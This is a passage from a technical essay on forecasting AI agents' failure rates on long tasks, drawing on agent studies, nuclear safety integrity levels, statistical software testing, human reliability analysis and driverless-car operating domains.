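| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | 31% | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard drops from 5.5% to 1.1% because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, not because the agent becomes more careful as it works. An analyst who assumed that the hazard would stay at 5.5% would predict 6% success at 50 steps instead of 31%.

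Pooling also lowers the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. In this example, the horizons are about 4.2 and 17.4 steps, a ratio of 0.24, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.25. METR's low ratios are therefore compatible with a constant hazard on each task if the tasks differ enough, but other explanations are also possible because many kinds of curve can give a ratio of 0.24.

Ord pointed out this effect himself and also applied it to people. In METR's data, people had about a 50% success rate on 90-minute tasks. If their hazard rate were constant, they would succeed on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than agents at noticing and undoing their mistakes, or the group may have included stronger and weaker workers.

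### Ten models on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect of length more directly. The researchers wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and divided them evenly into four bands by the estimated time a human would need. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. The table gives results for the simpler harness. The partial-credit scores show how much of a task the agents completed, where 1 means all of it.

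| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than a constant error rate would predict. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat the 30–120-minute tasks as four times as long, so a constant error rate would predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%. The model succeeded on only 22.2% of them.

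This conclusion depends on the factor of four. Measured in human time, a task of at least 30 minutes is at least six times as long as one of at most five. With a factor of six, the predicted success rate is 19%, and the model did slightly better than that. DeepSeek V3 departs much further from a constant hazard per human minute. It succeeded on 92.9% of the shortest tasks. With a constant hazard, it would succeed on at most about 17% of tasks at least 24 times as long, but it succeeded on 79.8% of them.

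Human time is the wrong measure of task length for some of this work. Khanal and colleagues estimate that document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person just as long. A language model can read five long files much faster than a person can. This probably explains why partial credit barely falls on document tasks as human time increases, but halves on software tasks. A company forecasting failures on longer tasks should therefore count the steps that depend on one another, separately for each kind of work.

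Scores on short tasks also poorly predicted which model would do better on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but scored 34.3% and 54.5% on the longest. GLM-4.5 Air scored highest on the shortest tasks but came fourth on the longest.

In a trial run, three models reached their free daily usage limits after the short tasks but before the long ones. Counting only the finished runs inflated their success rates by up to 15%, so the researchers switched to paid services for the main study.

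### Does the risk rise within a run?

The assumption of a constant hazard also fails if an agent becomes more error-prone during a task. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task, such as keeping track of account balances or applying a series of edits to a text. A program checked every answer. A curve of the *p*ᴺ type fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of the long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this drop as evidence of a rising hazard.

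Step accuracy can fall over a long task even when the risk of a first mistake is constant, because it also counts the steps after that mistake. For example, one wrong balance can make every later balance wrong. With a 3% risk at each step of a 30-step run, and no recovery, average accuracy is 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten. A fall in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the risk is rising. To measure the risk at a given step, a tester has to look only at runs that were correct up to that step.

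Mittal's fourth kind of task is better evidence of rising risk. The agent had to follow a hidden chain, where it could see each link only by inspecting the one before. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, and 87% of the time with eight. If the hazard were constant, the model would succeed 0.87², or 76%, of the time with 16 links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 67% of the time with eight links and never with 16, where a constant hazard predicts 45%. These are old models, and the percentages are consistent with just 15 runs each, but chance is unlikely to explain drops this large.

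The paper also projects success at the lengths of well-known benchmarks, but these projections don't follow from its average step reliability of 0.61. For eight steps the projection is 42%, while 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The gap may arise because Mittal averaged separate projections for each model and task. Some of these combinations hardly ever failed, so they would keep the average high at any length, as the easy tasks do in the pooled example.

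Sinha and colleagues used experiments to separate the causes. In their running-total test, with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, success would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones and varied how many were wrong.

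Even with a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. This is a rising hazard in the strict sense, because only the length of the history had changed. Mistakes in the history lowered accuracy further, and more mistakes lowered it more. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue an error-filled text with more errors. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes.

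Shortening the history removes old mistakes, but it can also remove information that the model needs. When Mittal gave models only a summary of the current state and the most recent turns, success fell more steeply as tasks got longer than it did when models saw the full history.

In the simple *p*ᴺ model, it makes no difference whether one error leads to others, because the first has already ruined the task. Khanal and colleagues overlook this when they blame clustered errors for the steep fall in success. With the same average error rate per step, clustering produces more flawless runs. If an agent gets each of ten steps wrong 10% of the time, independent errors leave 35% of runs flawless. If each run is instead either all right or all wrong, 90% are flawless. Human-error formulas in the nuclear industry, covered in the next section, assume that errors lead to more errors. For an agent,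 this matters only if it could still have rescued the task after the first error.

### Errors that stay in the run

In a November 2026 study of 95 failed agent runs, the median decisive error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agent later encountered evidence that contradicted the error, but none of these agents corrected it. For example, an agent might assume early on that a customer's order is in a particular database, get an empty result when it searches there, and explain the result away instead of questioning the assumption.

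If errors were rare and equally likely at every point, the median error would fall near the middle of the run. A constant rate puts the median 18% of the way through only when about 97% of all runs contain an error. So errors probably concentrate near the start, where an agent interprets the request and chooses an approach. But an agent that goes wrong may also continue for a long time afterwards, which lengthens the run and makes the error look earlier.

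A language model annotated the runs, so the labels may misplace where some errors began, and the model, judging with hindsight, may have found contrary evidence clearer than it was to the agent at the time. A more serious limitation is that the study included only failed runs, which left out any in which an agent made a mistake, noticed it and went on to succeed. The study is good evidence about how failed runs unfold, but it can't show how often agents recover from their mistakes.

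Evidence suggests that newer agents do recover from errors. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The models Mittal tested rarely recovered after an error, but they were older, and their task was an artificial one with a single right answer at each step, which gives few clues that something is wrong. A programming agent, by contrast, can run its code and see it crash.

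### Entry, recovery and failure

A more realistic model lets an error enter without ending the task. At any moment the agent is on track, carrying an error that it could still correct, or past saving. Let *e* be the chance that an error enters at a given step, and *R* the share of errors that the agent finds and undoes before they do lasting harm. If the errors don't affect one another,

success rate ≈ (1 − *e* × (1 − *R*))ᴺ

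The share *R* depends on whether the agent corrects an error before making it permanent. If at each step an agent has a 9% chance of correcting an error and a 1% chance of making it permanent, for instance by sending the customer a refund, it recovers nine times out of ten. Evidence against the error helps only if the agent acts on it. The formula leaves out the steps spent on recovery and any error still uncorrected when the task ends, so its result is slightly optimistic.

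With an error entering at 1% of steps, recovery has these effects:

| Share of errors recovered | Steps at 50% success | Success over 5 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 95.1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 138 | 97.5% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 693 | 99.5% | 60.6% |
| 99% | 6,931 | 99.95% | 95.1% |

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and never recovers still completes about 95% of five-step tasks, because it usually makes no errors. Over 500 steps, more than 99% of runs contain at least one error, so almost every successful run includes a recovery. Two agents with the same error rate can therefore have similar success rates on short tasks but very different ones on long tasks, depending on how often they recover. Short tests are also a poor way to measure recovery, because a hundred five-step runs contain only about five errors.

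Raising the recovery share from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, just as halving the rate of new errors would. Developers can choose whichever is easier. They can also add recovery from outside the model by having the harness check the work at intervals and restart from the last good point.

Suppose a 100-step task has ten parts of ten steps each, and each step is 99% reliable. Without checks, the agent succeeds 37% of the time. Now add a check after each part that catches 90% of faulty parts, never rejects a good one, and makes the agent redo whatever it rejects. A part that passes the check is then correct with probability

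0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.096 × 0.1) = 0.990

and all ten are correct 90% of the time. The agent does only about 9% more work.

When a long task is split into short ones, the gain comes from checking the parts rather than from the split itself. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks, and they calculate that this would raise an agent's success rate on the whole task towards its rate on one short task. But the whole task succeeds only if every part does. DeepSeek V3 completes 92.9% of the short tasks, so it would complete four in a row about 74% of the time, below the 79.8% it already achieves on the longest tasks.

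The 90% figure also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. GPT-5's results suggest that this is often false, since an agent that always fails one kind of task will fail it again after a restart. A checker built on the same model may miss the same errors, and voting among models also has this weakness. A restart also can't undo an action that has already affected somebody, so refunds have to be checked before they are paid.

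Simple warning signs can't replace checking an agent's work. Khanal and colleagues built an alarm for runs in which an agent's choice of tools suddenly became disorderly. On the longest tasks, it went off in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs but in none of Llama 3.1 8B's, even though Llama failed 92% of its runs. A weak agent can therefore fail consistently without setting off the alarm. The researchers also gave each agent a notepad for recording what it had learned, but this didn't improve partial credit on long tasks for any of the ten models and made results worse for six.

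A company can measure recovery on its own work by planting known errors in test runs and counting how many the agent removes, as Sinha and colleagues did by planting wrong answers in the history. It would need to plant many errors to get a precise estimate. If an agent removes 18 of 20, its true recovery share could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If errors enter at 1% of steps, that range puts the 50% horizon between about 220 steps and more than 5,000. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own, because the agent has no earlier reasoning that supports them.

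## How nuclear and process plants report failure

An agent has to make an error before anyone can see whether it recovers. Safety equipment in a chemical plant or nuclear power station poses a similar problem, because it may sit idle for years and then have to work immediately. A shutdown system with no recorded failures may never have had to act. Engineers in these industries therefore give a failure figure for a specific function, such as closing a valve when tank pressure passes a limit, rather than one rate for the whole plant. They also state how often the plant will need that function and under what conditions.

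### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, uses two measures of failure. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, it uses the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function doesn't work when the plant needs it. For a function that acts more often or runs constantly, such as holding a reactor's temperature within safe limits, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

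Each measure has four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC (2003) gives them in IEC 61511, its version of the standard for process plants:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

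The columns look very different partly because they use different units. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. If a plant needs a shutdown function once a year and the function fails on 1% of demands, it fails about once in 100 years. The two frequencies are nearly the same, although one figure is 0.0001% per hour and the other is 1% per demand.

The level that a function needs depends on how often danger arises and how often the plant can tolerate harm. The equipment maker Omron reproduces IEC's formula in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

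required probability of failure on demand = tolerable rate of harm ÷ rate of demands

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every five years, and the operator will accept one rupture in 1,000 years. The shutdown function can then fail on at most 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5% of demands, which is SIL 2. If the pressure starts to rise dangerously once a year, the tank will rupture about once every 200 years, five times as often, even though the shutdown function is as reliable as before. The IEC therefore requires operators to compare the actual rate of demands with the rate they assumed.

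Aviation counts flight hours instead. Its target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours includes all time in the air, whether or not the crew needs a particular function. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the traditional requirement for life-critical systems per mission, as a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ over one to ten hours. The unit matters because a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

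Much the same distinction applies to AI agents. A failure rate per demand suits an agent that answers separate customer requests, but an agent that watches a company's servers all night has no obvious demand to count, so a rate per hour suits it better.

### What engineers state beside the figure

Under IEC 61511, the specification of a safety function must state what the function does, the safe state it should bring about and the criteria for success. It must also give the assumed sources and rate of demands on the function, the required response time, how often staff will test the equipment, and how they clear an override. Finally, it must cover the plant's modes of operation, such as startup and normal running, and the most extreme temperature, humidity, vibration and electrical interference the equipment is likely to meet.

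The specification sets a separate limit on false alarms. If a valve closes unnecessarily, production stops but the plant is in its safe state, so this isn't a dangerous failure. An agent's unnecessary handovers to people could likewise have their own limit.

Some faults create a need for the protection system and disable it at the same time. For instance, if the control system and the shutdown system use the same kind of sensor, one defect can let the pressure rise and keep the shutdown system from detecting it. The IEC therefore tells analysts to look for shared causes before they multiply the failure rates of separate protection layers.

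Software is often assigned an integrity level without anyone measuring how often it fails. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain that software inherits the level of the function it serves, and that each level comes with a failure rate. IEC 61508 recommends development methods for each level but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets the rate. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the rate to an assessor, although they think this should be routine. A buyer who hears that software is "SIL 3" may therefore be learning only how a team wrote it.

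Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is more cautious about software. Its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) advises inspectors not to accept a probability of failure on demand below about 30% for a computer-based system unless the operator can justify it. To justify a lower figure, the operator has to show that the developer worked to a high standard and that an independent team has searched the finished system for faults. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing.

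### The zero-failure rule

Statistical testing here means operational testing. The tester draws demands at random from the operational profile and returns the system to the same starting state before each one. With enough trials, the number of failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If a system fails on a share *p* of demands, its chance of passing *n* independent trials in a row is

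(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, so that a system as bad as *p* would rarely pass. Taking logarithms gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood give the resulting numbers of trials:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence |
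|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 46 |
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A test can allow for failures, but it then needs more trials. To show a failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The tester has to set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting. If the developers repair the system after a failure, the count starts again because the repaired system is a new one.

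Good systems often fail this test. An agent that fails on 0.5% of demands, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. It would need a true failure rate of about 0.017% to have a 95% chance of passing. A company that expects its agent to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

The 95% is also easy to misread. Strictly, it limits how often a bad system would pass, although Ladkin and Littlewood describe it as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. If a team tests 20 versions of an agent that all fail on 1% of demands, one will pass on average, and the team may then claim that this version's failure rate is below 1%.

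### When past success is evidence

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. The rule requires only 30 million hours at 95% confidence, but Ladkin and Littlewood reject the case because the operating system keeps information in memory from startup to shutdown, so each run is a single trial. If each run lasted 1,000 hours, the logs would contain 100,000 trials, not 100 million. An agent that keeps notes from one customer to the next has the same problem.

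The mathematics covers only programs that always give the same output for the same input and don't carry information over between demands. Only the second restriction is a serious obstacle for agents. The zero-failure rule requires only a fixed chance of failure on each trial, and an agent whose answers vary at random still has one if the tester draws each demand from the same profile and resets the agent each time.

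The other conditions are that the chance of failure stays constant, that the tester detects every failure, and that future inputs have exactly the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not enough. In their example, an unusual combination of inputs switches software into a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The old logs don't contain that combination, so they can't be used to predict failures in a new plant where it occasionally occurs.

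This is stricter than necessary for a modest claim. The lower the claimed failure rate, the more closely the test has to match real use. If one demand in 1,000 triggers the maintenance mode, the mode adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. That hardly matters to a company that wants a rate below 1%, but it is ten times the limit for a company that wants 0.01%.

A similar correction works for imperfect detection if someone has measured the detection rate. If an oracle catches 80% of failures, 300 trials with no recorded failures show that the recorded rate is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1% ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%.

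Conditions that never varied during the test are harder to allow for. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which developers told assessors that they had deliberately avoided making their software depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a signal jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. The dependence would not have shown up in any number of runs with a good signal.

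### Rates that testing can't reach

Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test a flight system whose chance of failure in ten hours is 10⁻⁹. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so the first failure in a test of one copy would take an average of 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years.

Faster testing helps only when a system acts rarely. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's estimate of the testing time drops to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, and testing each one takes about as long as handling it in flight. This is one reason regulators can hope to test an emergency shutdown system thoroughly enough, but not an autopilot.

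Could a team instead extrapolate from the bugs it has already fixed? Butler and Finelli examined data on a program whose failure rate per input fell as its developers removed bugs:

| Bugs removed | Failure rate per input |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 6 | 0.08% |

If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Adams found similarly rare faults, the "5,000-year" faults, in IBM's commercial products. The fixes in the table also varied greatly in how much they helped. The third cut the failure rate by a factor of 41, while the fourth cut it by only a fifth.

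Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit from another direction, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an assessor starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for *t* hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another *x* hours without failing is

*t* ÷ (*t* + *x*)

A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and about a 1% chance of another 100,000. An assessor who is confident of a billion failure-free hours after a much shorter test must be relying on something else, such as trust in the developers or their methods. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support so strong a claim. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively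 modest".

ONR considers 0.01% the lowest probability of failure on demand that an operator can justify with current techniques for a single computer-based safety system. This is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If a plant has several systems for its most important safety functions and one is computer-based, ONR expects at least one of the others not to use a computer.

Grading usually limits how low a failure rate a developer can confirm for an agent. A developer can run many copies at once, so 30,000 trials needn't take long, but grading them takes 2,500 hours if a person spends five minutes on each. An automatic grader is cheaper, but if it wrongly fails one good result in 1,000, it will report about 30 failures for a perfect agent. A company can realistically test whether its agent fails on fewer than 1% of a given kind of request, and perhaps 0.1%. To keep failures rarer than that,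 it needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent, such as a cap on payments.

### Human error rates that depend on conditions

Nuclear plant workers' error rates change with the situation. Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person will make an error in a specified task under specified conditions, which makes it a closer precedent for agents than valve failure rates are.

SPAR-H, a method from Idaho National Laboratory that US regulators use widely, starts from two nominal error rates, 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst then adjusts them for eight factors: the time available, stress, complexity, training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty and how the organisation works. In the method's 2005 manual, three of the factors have these multipliers:

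| Factor | Condition | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | High | 2 |
| | Extreme | 5 |
| Complexity | Moderate | 2 |
| | High | 5 |
| Procedures | Available but poor | 5 |
| | Incomplete | 20 |
| | Missing | 50 |

Suppose an operator has to work out which pipe is leaking. Stress is high (×2), the problem is moderately complex (×2) and the written procedure is poor (×5). The combined multiplier *M* is 20, which turns the nominal 1% into 20%. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H corrects the result so that it can't exceed 100%. With a nominal rate *P*,

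error rate = *P* × *M* ÷ (*P* × (*M* − 1) + 1)

In this case, the error rate is 0.2 ÷ 1.19, or 16.8%. Closing the right valve afterwards is an action under high stress, so its error rate is 2 × 0.1%, or 0.2%. Adding the two gives a 17% chance that the operator fails. With normal stress, an ordinary problem and a good procedure, the total would be 1.1%. The conditions make failure about 15 times as likely for the same person doing the same job.

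### A second error after a first

A plant may have a second operator check the diagnosis. If the checker would miss an error 1% of the time and the two people failed independently, both would fail in 0.17% of cases. But colleagues who share a room, a screen and a theory about what is wrong tend to make the same mistake. THERP, an older method that Swain and Guttmann published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1983, has formulas for the chance of a second error given the first, and SPAR-H adopted them. In these formulas, *P* is the chance of the second error by itself.

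| Dependence | Chance of a second error after a first | With *P* = 1% | Both fail in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *P* | 1% | 0.17% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*) ÷ 20 | 6% | 1.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*) ÷ 7 | 15% | 2.5% |
| High | (1 + *P*) ÷ 2 | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 16.8% |

The analyst chooses a level by asking whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether they are close together in time and place, and whether any new information arrives in between. This choice matters more than any of the multipliers above because it can change the result by a factor of up to 100. It also limits how much a better checker can help. Even a checker who never errs when working alone would repeat one error in 20 under low dependence and one in two under high dependence.

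Developers who add a reviewing agent can measure this number instead of choosing it from a table. They can collect cases the first agent got wrong, have the reviewer check them, and count how many it misses. Testing the reviewer on ordinary work would give them only *P*.

### How well the human estimates match

SPAR-H's multipliers are less scientific than they look. The method's main documents don't clearly explain where the multipliers came from, so two of its developers traced them in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007). Most go back to THERP, whose own numbers rest partly on expert judgement.

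Comparisons with real error rates are moderately encouraging. In a 1997 British exercise, Kirwan and colleagues had 30 practitioners use THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error rates for 30 tasks whose true rates were known. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate, and about 40% were within a factor of three. That is accurate enough to tell a risky task from a safe one, but not to make a forecast, since an estimate of 17% that could be wrong by a factor of ten covers everything from 1.7% to certain failure.

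In later research, teams of analysts tried to predict how 14 crews would handle accidents in a control-room simulator at Halden, Norway. The teams often gave very different estimates for the same action. The simulator runs could show which actions were hardest, but 14 crews were too few to confirm a low error rate. By the zero-failure rule, even if none of the crews makes an error, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

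Even if each multiplier were right, multiplying them assumes that each factor changes the error rate by the same ratio whatever the other conditions are. That assumption can be badly wrong for agents. In the QuoteBench experiment, the extra layer of command interpretation made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures 13 times as frequent with one set of commands and cut them to a fifth with the other, so no single multiplier could describe that layer's effect.

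Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) object in *TEAM-SimHRA* that the established methods also treat error as something that happens to one operator at a time. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew held on to a wrong explanation for nearly 138 minutes despite mounting evidence against it. The researchers replaced fixed error rates with a simulation in which language-model agents play the crew, and the simulated delay was 134.8 minutes. A moderating agent secretly gave the others corrective instructions whenever their behaviour became historically implausible, which makes the close match less impressive. Even with these corrections, the simulations passed only 43.5% of the plausibility checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl.

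### Whether a design fault can have a probability

All the multipliers and bands above assume that failure has a probability. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that engineers have borrowed too much from hardware in applying this assumption to software. A valve fails at random because parts wear out, corrode or break, and engineers can measure how often valves of that type fail. Software fails because of a mistake in its design, not wear, and it will fail in the same way every time the same circumstances occur until somebody changes the design.

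Khlaaf mainly criticizes failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each can fail. AI researchers have proposed using it for language models. Khlaaf objects that it is meant to find broken parts, whereas software can do harm when every part works as designed. Khlaaf calls measuring software safety through random failures "technically infeasible" and unhelpful for finding the design faults behind the failures. Khlaaf would start by defining the system's operating domain, which a later section covers.

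Software-reliability researchers agree that software failures are systematic, but they deny that this rules out assigning them a probability. Ladkin and Littlewood model a program as either always right or always wrong on each possible input, so the uncertainty is about which input comes next. Butler and Finelli, who did much to show the limits of testing, use the same model. Zhao adds that the assessor also doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

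For example, suppose a booking program crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. The crash is deterministic, but if one customer in 200 has such a name, the program fails on 0.5% of bookings. A company with more customers called O'Brien will have a higher failure rate with the same software, so the probability of failure depends on both the program and its users.

This reply seems right but incomplete. Khlaaf adds that machine-learning models behave unpredictably, which makes hardware methods even less suitable, but unpredictable output doesn't rule out a probability of failure either. An agent may, for instance, fail on a given input 30% of the time instead of always or never. Agents also have systematic failures in the old sense. In the chemical-hazard tests, Qwen failed on the same three substances in all ten runs.

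Still, Khlaaf is right on several practical points. A failure rate doesn't tell developers what to fix. Running three identical copies of a program doesn't protect against a design fault. And a developer can't look up the failure rate of a new agent in a handbook, as an engineer can for a common type of valve. It is also "infeasible" to test for a rate of one failure in a billion hours, though not for a rate of 1%, which a few hundred well-chosen trials can test.

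*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) takes a position between the two. Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Standards have to cover every case, so they are unlikely to require a number. A developer who only follows the standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement was possible. ONR's advice to inspectors fits this view because it bases the case for software mainly on examining the design and how the developers worked, with statistical testing as support.

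The probabilistic reply doesn't cover people who are trying to make the system fail. An operational profile describes how often inputs occur in ordinary use. An attacker who learns that apostrophes crash the booking program can send only inputs that contain them, which raises the failure rate from 0.5% to 100%. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

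## How driverless cars tie crash rates to operating conditions

The operating domain, which Khlaaf would define first, comes from the car industry. An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. Under SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, these conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as any kinds of road or traffic that must be present or absent. A robotaxi's ODD might include the streets of Phoenix by day and night, but exclude snow and unpaved roads.

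ISO 34503, an international standard for describing these domains, sorts the conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery means road types, junctions, signs and temporary changes such as roadworks. Environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car's own motion.

Robotaxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, are at Level 4 of the six levels in J3016. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains that automation at this level does all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. When conditions move outside the operational design domain (ODD), a Level 3 car can prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, but a Level 4 car may have no one there. It has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal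 risk condition by itself, for example by pulling over and stopping. Waymo's cars can also request help from a remote worker when a scene is confusing.

An ODD can also be a legal limit. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, sent to a California regulator, refers to a larger ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The expansion added areas including San Diego and Sacramento.

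### Checking that a car is still inside

The simplest monitor compares each measured condition with a permitted range, but this doesn't work well when conditions interact. If 60 mph is fine on a dry road and 30 mph is fine in heavy rain, separate ranges for speed and rain would also allow 60 mph in heavy rain.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, draw the boundary from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition gets a score that is 1 at that exact condition and falls towards 0 for conditions less like it. To judge a new situation, the monitor combines its scores:

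affinity = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …

If the situation scores 0.6 against one recorded condition, 0.5 against another and close to 0 against the rest, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The monitor counts the situation as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many acceptable conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake.

Christensen and colleagues deliberately ignore how often each condition occurred. They merge near-identical records before drawing the boundary, so a condition recorded once counts as much as one recorded a thousand times. This makes sense for a boundary, but the resulting ODD doesn't include the share of driving done in each condition, which the weighted sum requires. Two fleets with the same cars and the same ODD can have very different crash rates if one drives mostly at noon and the other mostly at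 2 a.m.

A monitor also has to detect the relevant condition. If a car's cameras miss a row of traffic cones, a monitor that uses the same cameras may miss them too. The control and shutdown systems in the previous section had the same weakness when they shared pressure sensors.

### Adding frequencies to the domain

In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes attaching a probability to each part of an operational design domain (ODD). The modeller starts with a structured list of what can occur, such as types of railway line, signals and weather. The modeller then uses the list to divide all possible situations into classes and gives each class its probability of occurring in use. The ODD can then also serve as an operational profile, from which testers can draw test cases in realistic proportions.

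A real domain has too many classes to estimate one at a time, so the modeller enters how common each condition is overall and how the conditions depend on one another, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. Algorithms then calculate the probabilities of the combinations.

Dependencies between operating conditions can change the overall failure rate a lot. Suppose it is foggy 5% of the time and dark 40% of the time. Fog and darkness would then coincide 2% of the time if they are unrelated, but the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 5%. If a system fails on 10% of demands in foggy darkness and 0.1% otherwise, its overall failure rate is about 0.1% if fog and darkness never coincide, 0.3% if they are unrelated, and 0.6% if fog occurs only in the dark.

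Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. The proposal also requires estimates of how often each class occurs. Wiesbrock argues that even a rough model of these frequencies is better than none, which seems right for common conditions. For rare conditions, a rough estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make their estimated contribution to the failure rate wrong by the same factor.

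### How Waymo matches its human benchmark

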